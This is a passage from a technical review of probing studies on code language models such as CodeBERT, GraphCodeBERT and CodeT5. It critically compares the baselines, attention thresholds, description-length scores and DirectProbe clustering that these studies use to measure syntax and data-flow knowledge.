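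A linear probe on ELMo predicted English parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a small neural network did so with 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe got 71.2% and the network got 92.8%. Their selectivities, the differences between these accuracies, are 26.0 and 4.5, so the network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo even though it is slightly higher. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, the same kind of network got 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the control labels. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

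Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They argue that memorising is part of knowing a language. This applies even more to code, where the keyword `while` has a fixed role and a probe that memorises that role has learned something true.

Another objection is that the control score doesn't depend on the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2% on the control task from ELMo's first layer but about 65% from the second, presumably because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

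Selectivity sometimes adds little information beyond the raw score. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the control scores barely changed while the language models were training, so for many tasks the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the raw-score curve, shifted up or down. For two tasks about grammatical dependencies, selectivity rose steadily but was negative throughout. Selectivity also adds little for the type probes of Gorgone and Carcassi, whose control probes scored at about chance.

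Researchers still use the method widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the standard way to put a probe's accuracy in context. Researchers have also adapted the method to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives every hidden state at a given position the same random label, so the control probe can succeed only by working out the position. Code probes could use this control too, because position predicts a lot about a program. For example, a Java method starts with its modifiers and return type and ends with a closing brace.

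### Counting the effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov account for this by treating the probe as a way to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Their score, the description length, is the number of bits in the message, and lower is better.

In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of $t_1$ labels costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way up to block $S$:

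$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Here $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples assigns to the correct labels. With eight possible types, encoding a label takes 3 bits before any training. Once the probe gives the correct type a probability of one half, it takes 1 bit. If one probe reaches that level after 10 examples and another only after 1,000, the second needs almost 2,000 more bits in total, even if the two end up equally accurate.

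Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with ELMo, using a neural network with two hidden layers as the probe. The lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real labels | Accuracy: random labels | Length: real labels | Length: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

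For the word vectors, the probe needs much more data to memorise the random labels than to learn real parts of speech, so description length shows that the vectors contain the parts of speech more clearly. Accuracy is higher on the random labels, which would suggest the opposite. Accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while description length ordered them correctly in all ten.

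Description length also separates trained from random models more clearly than accuracy does. When the task was to name the type of a phrase, replacing ELMo's trained weights with random ones lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 77.6% but almost doubled the description length, from 570,000 to 1,081,000 bits.

A code study can get some of this benefit by varying only the amount of training data, as Karmakar and Robbes did. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by almost five points on average, which they took as a sign that the information is not very easy to access.

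### Which comparisons do the code studies make?

| Comparison | What a clear gap rules out | Code studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings or a simple rule | That the answer follows from the token or another surface feature | Wan and colleagues; Hernández López and colleagues; Troshin and Chirkova |
| Random layers | That any mixing of neighbouring vectors would do | Hernández López and colleagues |
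| Text-only model | That general training on language would do | Hernández López and colleagues; Karmakar and Robbes; Troshin and Chirkova |
| Control task | That the probe can fit arbitrary labels equally well | Gorgone and Carcassi |

Troshin and Chirkova chose a simple rule for each task. The rule for predicting a token's path from the root of the syntax tree is to choose the most common path for that subtoken. The rule for predicting the depth of the whole tree uses only the number of tokens in the snippet, and the rule for predicting a variable's name uses the words in the snippet, ignoring their order. Such rules are often harder to beat than chance. For example, the token count predicted tree depth better than always guessing the median.

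Anand and colleagues and Wu and colleagues train no classifier, so their results don't depend on what a probe can learn. Their clusters can still reflect token identity, so they need the other comparisons as much as studies that train probes do.

### What an English model already provides

AST-Probe, which rebuilds labelled syntax trees from hidden states, has the fullest set of comparisons, and its scores allow a rough division of the credit. In Python, GraphCodeBERT's F1 was 0.7545 and that of CodeBERT with random layers was 0.3710, a gain of 0.3835. RoBERTa, which was built for English, scored 0.6841, a gain of 0.3131. As a share of GraphCodeBERT's gain, that is

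$$\frac{0.6841 - 0.3710}{0.7545 - 0.3710} = \frac{0.3131}{0.3835} \approx 82\%.$$

The same calculation gives 83% for JavaScript and 84% for Go. So a model not trained specifically on code also has most of what distinguishes the best code model from the random one.

RoBERTa may well have seen code in training, so we can't conclude that 82% of the syntax comes from English. Hernández López and colleagues list its training data as a collection of books and English Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's articles on programming contain code samples. RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages, and the web has many programming tutorials. It is unclear how much code this added up to. To separate the effect of English from that of code, researchers would have to train a model on text with all code removed.

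Some of the ability could still come from English. English text has matching brackets, lists separated by commas, and nested phrases. A model that groups those could group parts of a program without knowing the programming language. This would be real information about syntax, but the model would not have learned it from programs.

The "random" model keeps CodeBERT's trained input embeddings and randomizes only the layers above them. These embeddings may already reflect what CodeBERT learned about individual tokens, for example that `for` and `while` behave alike. The gain of 0.3835 therefore measures only the contribution of the trained layers above the embeddings. A completely random model might well score lower, which would make the total effect of training larger.

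The baseline fits RoBERTa less well because it uses CodeBERT's embeddings. RoBERTa had much less exposure to code, so its own embeddings under random layers might score lower than 0.3710. Its trained layers would then contribute more than the 0.3131 indicates.

Mixing alone explains very little here. Putting random layers on top of CodeBERT's embeddings raised the score from 0.3573 to 0.3710, about 3% of the distance from the embeddings to GraphCodeBERT. This could have turned out differently, since ELMo's random layers produced most of the gain on grammatical relations. AST-Probe therefore gives good evidence that trained layers make syntax much easier to read. The evidence that training on code is responsible is weaker and rests on the remaining difference of 0.07 between GraphCodeBERT and RoBERTa.

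### Fifteen tasks with BERT as the zero point

*INSPECT*, a 2023 study by Karmakar and Robbes, makes a similar comparison across 15 Java tasks, each with the same number of examples for every possible answer. Some tasks concern single tokens, some involve counting or measuring complexity, and the rest involve detecting code that has been tampered with. Karmakar and Robbes ran a linear probe on every layer of eight code models and of BERT, then compared the models by their best layers.

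They treat BERT as zero and perfect accuracy as 100%, so that a code model's score is the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy of code model} - \text{accuracy of BERT}}{100 - \text{accuracy of BERT}}.$$

These are CodeBERT's results on nine of the tasks, in percent:

| Task | Chance | BERT | CodeBERT | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
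| Is a type name misspelled? | 50 | 89.9 | 95.3 | 53.5 |
| Has an assignment replaced a comparison? | 50 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 52.4 |
| Are two neighbouring tokens swapped? | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 40.7 |
| Is one identifier wrong? | 50 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 35.0 |
| Deepest indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 12.8 |
| Number of different variables | 10 | 22.5 | 31.1 | 11.1 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 7.5 |
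| Number of possible execution paths | 10 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 4.6 |
| Has a random keyword replaced another? | 50 | 62.4 | 61.5 | below BERT |

CodeBERT's lead over BERT is almost the same for misspelled types (5.4 points) and cyclomatic complexity (4.9 points), but the share in the last column is about seven times larger for misspelled types. This is mostly because BERT already scores high on misspelled types, which leaves a gap of only 10.1 points to close. For execution paths, the lead is 3.3 points and the gap is 71. The shares help show how much room is left, but they don't measure how much CodeBERT learned from code.

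The swapped-token task is more informative because BERT scores close to chance. CodeBERT gets 71.2%, and GraphCodeBERT, which started from CodeBERT's weights, gets 69.4%. The other six code models score only between 50.1% and 54.8%. Karmakar and Robbes think CodeBERT's replaced-token training may explain its score, since it taught the model to tell real code from code with plausible wrong tokens. If so, training on code isn't enough for a high score, and a probe's score may depend on how closely the model's training resembled the probing task.

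### Is one vector enough for a whole method?

For almost all of these tasks, the probe receives a single vector. BERT-type models put a special marker at the start of the input, and researchers often use that marker's vector to summarize everything that follows. Karmakar and Robbes chose it because storing the vectors of all tokens would have taken too much space. When discussing the code-length task, they warn that this vector may hold only limited information.

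This probably explains part of the low scores on counts and complexity. A linear probe can detect that a method contains seven different variables only if the model has already counted them and encoded the result in the summary vector. Masked-token training gives a model no obvious reason to do this. The variables' own vectors may contain all the information needed for the count, even if very little of it is in the summary vector.

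Using the summary vector might also favour BERT, whose training included using that vector to judge whether two sentences belong together. CodeBERTa, for example, trained without this task. BERT's third place on cyclomatic complexity could therefore partly reflect a better-trained summary vector rather than knowledge of program structure.

The summary vector does, however, do well on some properties of the whole method. It predicts whether a method contains a misspelled type with 95.3% accuracy, even though the answer can depend on a single token among hundreds. CodeBERT's summary vector also predicts which of five length ranges a method falls into with 82.8% accuracy. The models therefore do combine information from the whole method in the summary vector, and the counting tasks may be hard for other reasons. Karmakar and Robbes found that the models were much better at recognising a count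 of zero than any other count, which suggests that the summary vector records whether something occurs but not how often.

Length is another possible source of the scores. Longer methods tend to have more branches, and BERT gets 81.3% on the length task, so it could score above chance on complexity by using length alone. Karmakar and Robbes tried to limit this by asking for exact classes instead of a number on a scale. A baseline that predicts complexity from the token count, like the one Troshin and Chirkova used for tree depth, would show how much of the complexity score length alone could produce.

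For tasks on whole snippets, Troshin and Chirkova averaged the vectors of all subtokens instead of using a summary. Their models generally scored higher than those in *INSPECT*, and Karmakar and Robbes attribute this to easier tasks and less balanced data. Averaging may also have affected the scores, but measuring its effect would require running both kinds of probe on the same tasks. Averages can make counts harder to recover, because they preserve the proportion of tokens that are operators, for example, but a probe would also need the snippet's length to turn that into a count.

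### Hiding parts of the code

Troshin and Chirkova compared models and also changed the input to find out where a probe's score comes from. They gave PLBART and BERT three altered versions of the code: one with every punctuation mark masked, one with keywords masked, and one with identifiers replaced by neutral names such as `var1` and `var2`.

As on the scope task, hiding punctuation lowered scores the most in almost every case, and hiding keywords had little effect. Without punctuation, PLBART fell to about BERT's level or below, so its advantage from training on code largely disappeared. Renaming identifiers mostly didn't matter, except when the task was to predict a variable's name, because it removes the most useful clues.

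The result for identifiers is reassuring. If the probes had relied mainly on associations such as a variable called `i` tending to appear in loops, renaming should have lowered their scores on many tasks. The test is also fair because every occurrence of a variable gets the same new name, so the syntax tree keeps its shape and the data-flow edges don't change.

The result for punctuation is harder to interpret, because masking removes information that may be impossible to recover. Troshin and Chirkova count symbols such as `<` as punctuation, so two different expressions can become identical:

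```
(a < b)    →   MASK a MASK b MASK
(a > b)    →   MASK a MASK b MASK
```

Masking also makes opening and closing braces, which mark where a Java block begins and ends, look alike. The text then no longer fully determines its syntax tree, so the argument that every lossless encoding contains the tree doesn't apply. Masking keywords loses less information, because the punctuation around them often reveals what they were. In Java, a hidden word followed by parentheses with two semicolons inside is almost certainly `for`.

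So the drop in the scores shows that punctuation carries much of Java's structure, which is true whatever the model does, but it doesn't show how the model uses punctuation. A closer parallel to renaming identifiers would be to replace every opening brace with one unfamiliar symbol and every closing brace with another. This would preserve all the information, so a drop in the probe's score would show that the model depends on the familiar symbols.

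## Why have studies of the same code models reached opposite conclusions?

In 2022, Wan and colleagues concluded that attention in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT aligns strongly with the syntax tree. In 2024, Anand and colleagues studied the same two models, among others, and concluded that attention misses most of the relations in the tree and that the hidden states hold too little information to tell different kinds of identifiers apart. Both groups used Python functions from the same public collection and counted two tokens as related if they are directly under the same node of the tree.

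The measurements conflict much less than the conclusions. Wan and colleagues measured how many of the strong attention links are syntactic, while Anand and colleagues also measured how many of the syntactic links receive attention. A model can easily score high on the first measure and low on the second.

### How Wan and colleagues scored attention

In each attention head, every token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$ and every token $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, both of length $d$. The head turns their dot products into attention weights:

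$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i^{\top} k_l/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so a token that attends strongly to one other token can attend only weakly to the rest.

Wan and colleagues kept only the weights above a threshold $\theta$ of 0.3, which they took from a study of protein models. They then computed the share of these weights that link related tokens, over 5,000 snippets $c$:

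$$p = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{i,j}(c) > \theta]\, f(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{i,j}(c) > \theta]}.$$

The function $f$ is 1 if the two tokens have the same parent in the syntax tree and 0 otherwise. Pairs of neighbouring tokens don't count. CodeBERT's best head, in layer 11, scored 67.25%, and GraphCodeBERT's best head, in layer 12, scored 59%.

They also checked whether heads respond to a token's position or its content. A head that always attends to the next token produces nearly the same weights in every snippet, but the weights of the top-scoring CodeBERT head varied a lot between snippets.

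This check is useful, but it doesn't replace a baseline. In the four-line program from the first section, ignoring line breaks, only 4 of the 78 pairs of non-neighbouring tokens (about 5%) have the same parent. But a rule that links every token to the one two places later makes 12 links, and 4 of them (33%) are correct. It correctly links `x` and `1`, on either side of the equals sign, and the two parentheses around an argument. Wan and colleagues did not report what such a rule, or an untrained model, would score on their data, so it's hard to say how impressive 67.25% is.

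### Precision, recall and the threshold

Wan and colleagues measured precision. Anand and colleagues also computed recall, the share of related pairs that a head links, and found that it was very low at the same attention threshold of 0.3. They pointed out that this threshold discards more than 99.5% of all attention weights. In CodeBERT, only 0.14% of the weights are above it.

The 99.5% figure is less damning than it sounds because it follows largely from arithmetic. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a snippet of 200 tokens, that is at most 1.5% of the weights, whatever the model has learned. Most pairs of tokens are also unrelated, so a head that tracked syntax perfectly would give them no attention.

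The low recall is a stronger objection, but it is partly a result of the threshold. Suppose a head divides all of each token's attention equally among its siblings (the tokens with the same parent). If a token has four siblings, each gets a weight of 0.25, so the head's recall for that token is zero at a threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.05, it would find every sibling, as long as no token had more than 19.

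Anand and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and found that 0.05 gave most heads their best F-score, which combines precision and recall. At this threshold, the models linked 30 to 40% of the syntactic relations and around 50% of the data-flow relations. Anand and colleagues concluded that self-attention does not encode most code relations.

However, these recall figures describe only the head with the highest F-score in each layer. CodeBERT has 12 heads per layer, 144 in total, and different heads can cover different relations. If one head linked brackets to each other and another linked operators to their operands, each would have low recall even though the model covered both relations. The combined recall of all heads would be more informative, but it would also need a baseline, because some of the 144 heads will link almost any pair of tokens by chance.

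Anand and colleagues also found that the heads with the best precision often just attend to the next token. They argue that such heads score well because a token is always syntactically related to the next one, except across a line break. If Wan and colleagues applied their footnote as written, links between neighbouring tokens add nothing to the score, so this argument can't explain the 67.25%. The claim that neighbours are always related is also too strong. In `if var1 == var2:`, one of Anand and colleagues' own examples, `if` and `var1` are neighbours but not siblings, because they are three steps apart in the tree and siblings are two steps apart.

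In another experiment, they looked at which syntactic relations are missing from attention. They treated the attention weights above 0.05 as a graph and counted the edges they would have to add or delete to turn it into the graph of syntactic relations. The count was 1.5 to 2 times higher for the full syntax graph than for one that only linked keywords, operators and punctuation to each other. They concluded that attention doesn't encode the relations between these tokens and identifiers. In one example, `if` attends to the keyword `is` but not to the variable `ignore` that the condition tests.

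The increase shows that attention lacks many of these relations, but not that it lacks all of them. Suppose the full graph has 100 additional edges and attention contains 30 of them. Those 30 no longer have to be deleted, but the other 70 have to be added, so the number of edits rises by 40. The number rises whenever attention contains fewer than half of the additional edges.

The two groups also disagree about depth. Wan and colleagues found the best alignment in the deepest layers, while Anand and colleagues found that encoder models link fewer relations there. Both findings could be true if some deep heads make only a few strong links, most of them syntactic, which would give those heads high precision and low recall.

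### Simple rules that beat attention

*Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) supplied the missing baselines. Their dataset, CodeSyntax, contains 18,701 Python functions and 13,711 Java functions with more than 2 million labelled relations, such as the link from an assigned variable to its value or from an `if` to its `else`.

For each relation, they took the token at one end and checked whether its highest attention weight fell on the other end. They did this for every head, kept the best head for each type of relation, and averaged the results over the types. The two baselines also used the best setting for each type. One picks the token a fixed number of places later, and the other picks the next occurrence of a fixed keyword.

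The other end of a relation can be a whole block of code. The stricter version of the score requires the first token of the block, and the more lenient version accepts any token in it. The results, in percent, were these:

| Method | Python: first token | Python: any token | Java: first token | Java: any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | 43.6 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 69.4 |
| Fixed keyword | 15.7 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 40.9 |
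| Better of the two for each type | 49.4 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 75.7 |
| CuBERT | 39.2 | 64.3 | 39.7 | 72.1 |
| CodeBERT | 33.1 | 56.0 | 36.3 | 62.7 |
| RoBERTa | 34.5 | 49.4 | 34.7 | 59.8 |

Even CuBERT, another BERT-style model trained on code, did worse than the combined baseline in every column. On the strict score for Python, CodeBERT did slightly worse than RoBERTa, which was built for English, and GraphCodeBERT scored 39.3%, also below the fixed offset. On English sentences, however, RoBERTa scored 62.7%, higher than the 47.1% for the best offsets.

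The averages hide large differences between relations. In Python, an offset of two finds the first argument of a call 93.2% of the time, because only the opening parenthesis separates it from the function name. CuBERT's best head finds it 59.3% of the time. For the link from `if` to `else`, CuBERT gets 92.7% and the best offset only 5.7%. But a rule that picks the next `else` would probably also do well, and Shen and colleagues describe this result as keyword matching.

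They also examined 50 of CuBERT's errors for each of seven relations. In 45 of the Python errors on calls, the head attended to a parenthesis instead of the argument. This counts as an error in the test, but the model may lose little information, because in an encoder the parenthesis's vector can already contain information about the adjacent argument, collected in an earlier layer.

The errors on `if` and `else` are better evidence of a gap in the models' handling of syntax than the low averages are. In 34 of the 50 Python cases, the code had nested if-statements or several close together, so a model had to work out which `else` belonged to which `if`.

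The numbers from Shen and colleagues and those from Wan and colleagues could both be right. Strong attention links may often be syntactic, while simple positional rules find more of the syntactic relations than any single attention head does. The CodeSyntax results do undermine the stronger claim that attention shows an understanding of syntax.

### Counting semantic heads

Ma and colleagues extended the analysis of attention to control flow, control dependence and data dependence. For each statement, they divided the other tokens into those with the relation in question and the rest. They called a head a "semantic attention head" if it gave significantly more weight to the related tokens across many statements. These are the numbers of such heads, out of 144, on Java and on C/C++:

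| Model | Control dependence | Control flow | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 65 / 93 | 129 / 141 | 133 / 115 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71 / 86 | 136 / 139 | 135 / 124 |
| UniXcoder | 50 / 44 | 99 / 82 | 23 / 58 |
| CodeT5 | 77 / 91 | 130 / 128 | 111 / 120 |

In CodeBERT, about nine heads in ten count as semantic for control flow. The test is easy to pass because the statement that runs next is usually the next one in the text. A head that attends to nearby tokens will therefore give it more weight without representing control flow. The test also uses more than 10,000 inputs, so even a tiny difference in attention weight is statistically significant.

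The counts of semantic heads also conflict with Ma and colleagues' own probe results. Their classifiers, trained on the hidden states, recovered control dependence most easily of the three relations and control flow least easily. But control dependence has the fewest semantic heads in most of the table. It has none in the decoder models StarCoder and CodeLlama, even though the probes recovered all three relations from the early layers of these models. Ma and colleagues suggest that decoders give more weight to local information because their task is to predict the next token. The number of semantic heads therefore doesn't reliably indicate what a probe can recover from the hidden states.

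The overlap between languages in CodeBERT's heads for control dependence is harder to dismiss. Of the 65 heads that qualified in Java, 63 also qualified in C/C++, compared with about 42 expected if the two sets were independent. The overlap for control flow is barely informative, because sets of 129 and 141 heads out of 144 must share at least 126.

### What an attention weight leaves out

All of these studies treat a large attention weight as a strong influence. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, point out that a head also transforms the vector of every token before adding it up. If $A^{(h)}$ is the matrix of weights in head $h$ and $X$ contains the token vectors, the layer's attention output is

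$$Y = \sum_{h} A^{(h)} f^{(h)}(X), \qquad f^{(h)}(X) = X\, W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)},$$

where the two $W$ matrices are learned. A token with a high weight contributes almost nothing if its transformed vector is close to zero. This happens with the special markers at the start and end of the input, which receive a lot of attention in CodeBERT but contribute less than identifiers do.

Saad and Sharma therefore repeated Wan and colleagues' analysis using $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of the vector each token contributes. The best head in CodeBERT's second layer scored 83.4% on Python, compared with 54.8% for attention weights alone. In layer 4, the figures were 76.7% and 38.8%. Attention weights alone did better in a few layers, such as layer 3, where they scored 34% compared with 27.9%.

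These higher scores call for some caution because Saad and Sharma don't mention leaving out neighbouring tokens, and Wan and colleagues had found a head in layer 2 that mostly attends to the next token. The contributions also had to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the same threshold may select a different number of pairs. Still, the objection to relying on attention weights alone also applies to Anand and colleagues' recall figures.

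Two attention heads with the same attention pattern can affect the output differently. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) studied how CodeLlama-7B closes nested parentheses in lines such as `print(str(1`. Two heads attend mainly to the innermost call that is still open. One consistently makes the correct number of closing parentheses more likely. The other always favours exactly two, so it helps when two are needed and hurts when three or four are. Both heads would score the same if their attention were compared with the syntax tree.

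Some 2026 papers relate attention to the model's output instead of the syntax tree. *CodeTD* (2026) uses the shape of attention graphs to detect hallucinated code, which in its examples has weaker links to the prompt than correct code. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) compares attention patterns from correct and incorrect completions, and also feeds the models noise to see which patterns appear regardless of the input. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) tests whether Qwen2.5-Coder-7B can predict the output of deliberately obscured code. Success was associated with a small set of late heads attending strongly to the code, while other heads remained more sensitive to the instructions. Averaging over all heads could miss this pattern.

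### DirectProbe: testing hidden states without a classifier

The dispute extends to hidden states. Anand and colleagues object that the structural probe used by Wan and colleagues assumes a linear encoding. They used *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021), which trains no classifier. Zhou and Srikumar had found that the accuracy of the same classifier could vary by up to 8% between training runs, and that different representations may need different kinds of classifiers.

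DirectProbe sorts labelled points into clusters:

1. Each point starts as a cluster of its own.
2. The algorithm finds the two closest clusters with the same label and merges them, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label.
3. It repeats this until no more mergers are possible.

Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls do. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. To check for an overlap between clusters $C$ and $C'$, the algorithm looks for a flat boundary between them, given by a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

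$$w^{\top}x + b \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } x \in C, \qquad w^{\top}x + b \le -1 \ \text{ for all } x \in C'.$$

If such a boundary exists, the hulls don't overlap. A new point gets the label of the closest cluster, and accuracy is the share of held-out points labeled correctly.

Comparing the number of clusters with the number of labels shows whether a linear classifier, which draws flat boundaries, can separate the labels. If each label forms a single cluster, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. If one label forms a ring around another, the ring has to be split into several clusters, and no flat boundary can separate the two labels.

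The algorithm is greedy, so it may leave more clusters than necessary. This doesn't affect the basic comparison, because if the hulls of all the labels are separate, no merger is blocked and the algorithm ends with one cluster per label.

### What the last layer contains

Anand and colleagues applied DirectProbe to pairs of tokens in three tasks. The sibling task is to determine whether a keyword and another token have the same parent in the syntax tree. The distance task is to determine how far apart they are in the tree, from 2 to 6. The data-flow task is to assign one of the usual three labels to a pair of identifiers. The researchers concatenated the two tokens' hidden states for the sibling and data-flow tasks, and subtracted one from the other for the distance task.

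The table shows the accuracy for each label in the last layer of four of the smaller pretrained models. In the first two tasks, the second token is always an identifier.

| Task and correct label | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 | CodeT5+ (220M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not siblings | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Siblings | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Distance 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
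| Distance 3 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Distance 4 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Distance 5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Distance 6 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| No data-flow edge | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Comes from | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Computed from | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Anand and colleagues describe the accuracy on siblings and data flow as high. In their study, CodeT5 got about 22% of the pairs wrong on average across the three data-flow labels. Troshin and Chirkova's linear probe got 21% wrong on CodeT5's encoder, which they counted as no better than a simple baseline. The two studies differ in language and sampling, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they reached opposite verdicts on similar error rates mainly because only Troshin and Chirkova compared their result with name matching.

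Name matching would probably work well on Anand and colleagues' data too, so an accuracy of 0.94 on "comes from" edges doesn't show that GraphCodeBERT's hidden states contain more than names.

### Is the encoding linear?

DirectProbe usually found more clusters than labels, often about twice as many. Anand and colleagues concluded that the models encode syntax and data flow non-linearly, and that simple probes are therefore insufficient.

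For data flow, the last layers of CodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5 and PLBART each had four clusters for three labels, but the fourth cluster contained a single pair of tokens. Without that pair, flat boundaries would separate all the other 3,599 pairs by label. Zhou and Srikumar note that clusters of one or two points can count as noise. Anand and colleagues used the same pairs for every model, so one mislabelled or unusual pair could account for the extra cluster in all four.

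The way they combined the hidden states could also create extra clusters. In the four-line program, with $x_3$ again standing for the hidden state of the `x` in line 3, the two real edges and the two crossed pairs have the same midpoint:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big([x_3; x_1] + [y_4; y_2]\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([x_3; y_2] + [y_4; x_1]\big).$$

The left side of the equation lies in the convex hull of the edges, and the right side lies in the convex hull of the non-edges. Because the two sides are equal, the hulls overlap whatever the hidden states contain. This is the geometric version of the additive limit of Troshin and Chirkova's probe.

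Finding exactly one cluster per label would not have proved much either. The joined vectors have 1,536 entries, and each pair of labels has only about 2,400 training points. A flat boundary can almost always separate so few points in that many dimensions, even if their labels are random, unless the points have special relationships like the one above.

The distance task is a better test because, with only 768 entries per vector and about 2,080 training points per pair of labels, a flat boundary would almost never separate random labels. For keywords paired with identifiers, DirectProbe found exactly five clusters for the five distances in layer 5 of both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, so flat boundaries are enough to separate the training data in these layers. It found seven clusters in the last layer, and for keywords paired with any kind of token it found 9 to 11 even in layer 5. Several of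 the last-layer clusters for these mixed pairs contain hundreds of points, so this is the best evidence for a partly non-linear encoding.

A linear probe can still do well when the number of clusters is high. In Zhou and Srikumar's test on English parts of speech, the larger version of RoBERTa produced 1,487 clusters for 17 labels, yet a linear classifier got 99.97% of the training points right.

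If a linear probe recovers part of the syntax tree and beats good baselines, that part is linearly readable, even if the model also encodes other information non-linearly. Non-linear encoding matters more for negative results, where a linear probe fails and the researchers conclude that the model lacks the information.

### Do the models fail to encode identifier roles?

Anand and colleagues base their strongest negative claim on the distance task. The distance from a keyword to a name often reflects the name's role, so they expect the distances to form separate clusters if a model represents these roles. Because accuracy is poor beyond distance 2, they conclude that the hidden states do not encode information about different identifier types and syntactic structures.

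But the scores are well above chance. Each of the five distances makes up a fifth of the data, so guessing would give about 0.2. GraphCodeBERT's lowest score, 0.49 at distance 6, is more than twice that, and its average over the five distances is 0.61. This suggests that the model encodes partial information about distance.

The last layer is also a poor place to look. The structural probe and AST-Probe both read syntax best from the middle layers of these models. Anand and colleagues' appendix points the same way:

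| Model and layer | Distance 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CodeBERT, layer 12 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 12 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| UniXcoder, layer 5 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| UniXcoder, layer 12 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

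Each distance has about 260 test pairs, so small differences could be chance, but every model does better in layer 5 than in its last layer at every distance. The gap is largest for UniXcoder, whose last layer barely distinguishes the distances, although its fifth layer does about as well as GraphCodeBERT's.

Anand and colleagues did not run DirectProbe on an untrained model or on the input embeddings, so it is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from what the models learned. Some of the accuracy could come from the keyword alone, if some distances are more common after `def` than after `while`. The missing comparison weakens the positive results on siblings as much as the negative conclusion about roles.

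Distance is also an indirect measure of an identifier's role. A function's name is at distance 2 from `def`, and in `if ready:` the variable is at distance 2 from `if`, so the task gives these two different roles the same label. A model could represent both roles clearly and still do badly, because nothing in its training would lead it to group them by the number of branches in a parser's tree. The Spearman correlation of 0.85 that Wan and colleagues got for CodeBERT is compatible with these results, since it measures the order of distances over the whole tree rather than exact values between 2 and 6.

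A more direct test labels each token with its role. Ma and colleagues did this for Java with 36 labels, which distinguish, for example, a name in a parameter list from one used to access a field. They found that the models identify these roles well. Their probe was a non-linear classifier, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Their scores also combine identifiers with brackets, operators and keywords, many of which are much easier to label. Scoring identifiers separately and comparing the result with the score from the input embeddings would test Anand and colleagues' claim far better than tree distances can.

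## Do larger and newer code models hold more recoverable structure?

Probes mostly don't recover more structure from later code models than from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, even though the later models write much better code and have billions of parameters, compared with 125 million each for the earlier two. Anand and colleagues conclude that models with billions of parameters encode significantly less about code than models with a few hundred million, but their tables support a weaker claim.

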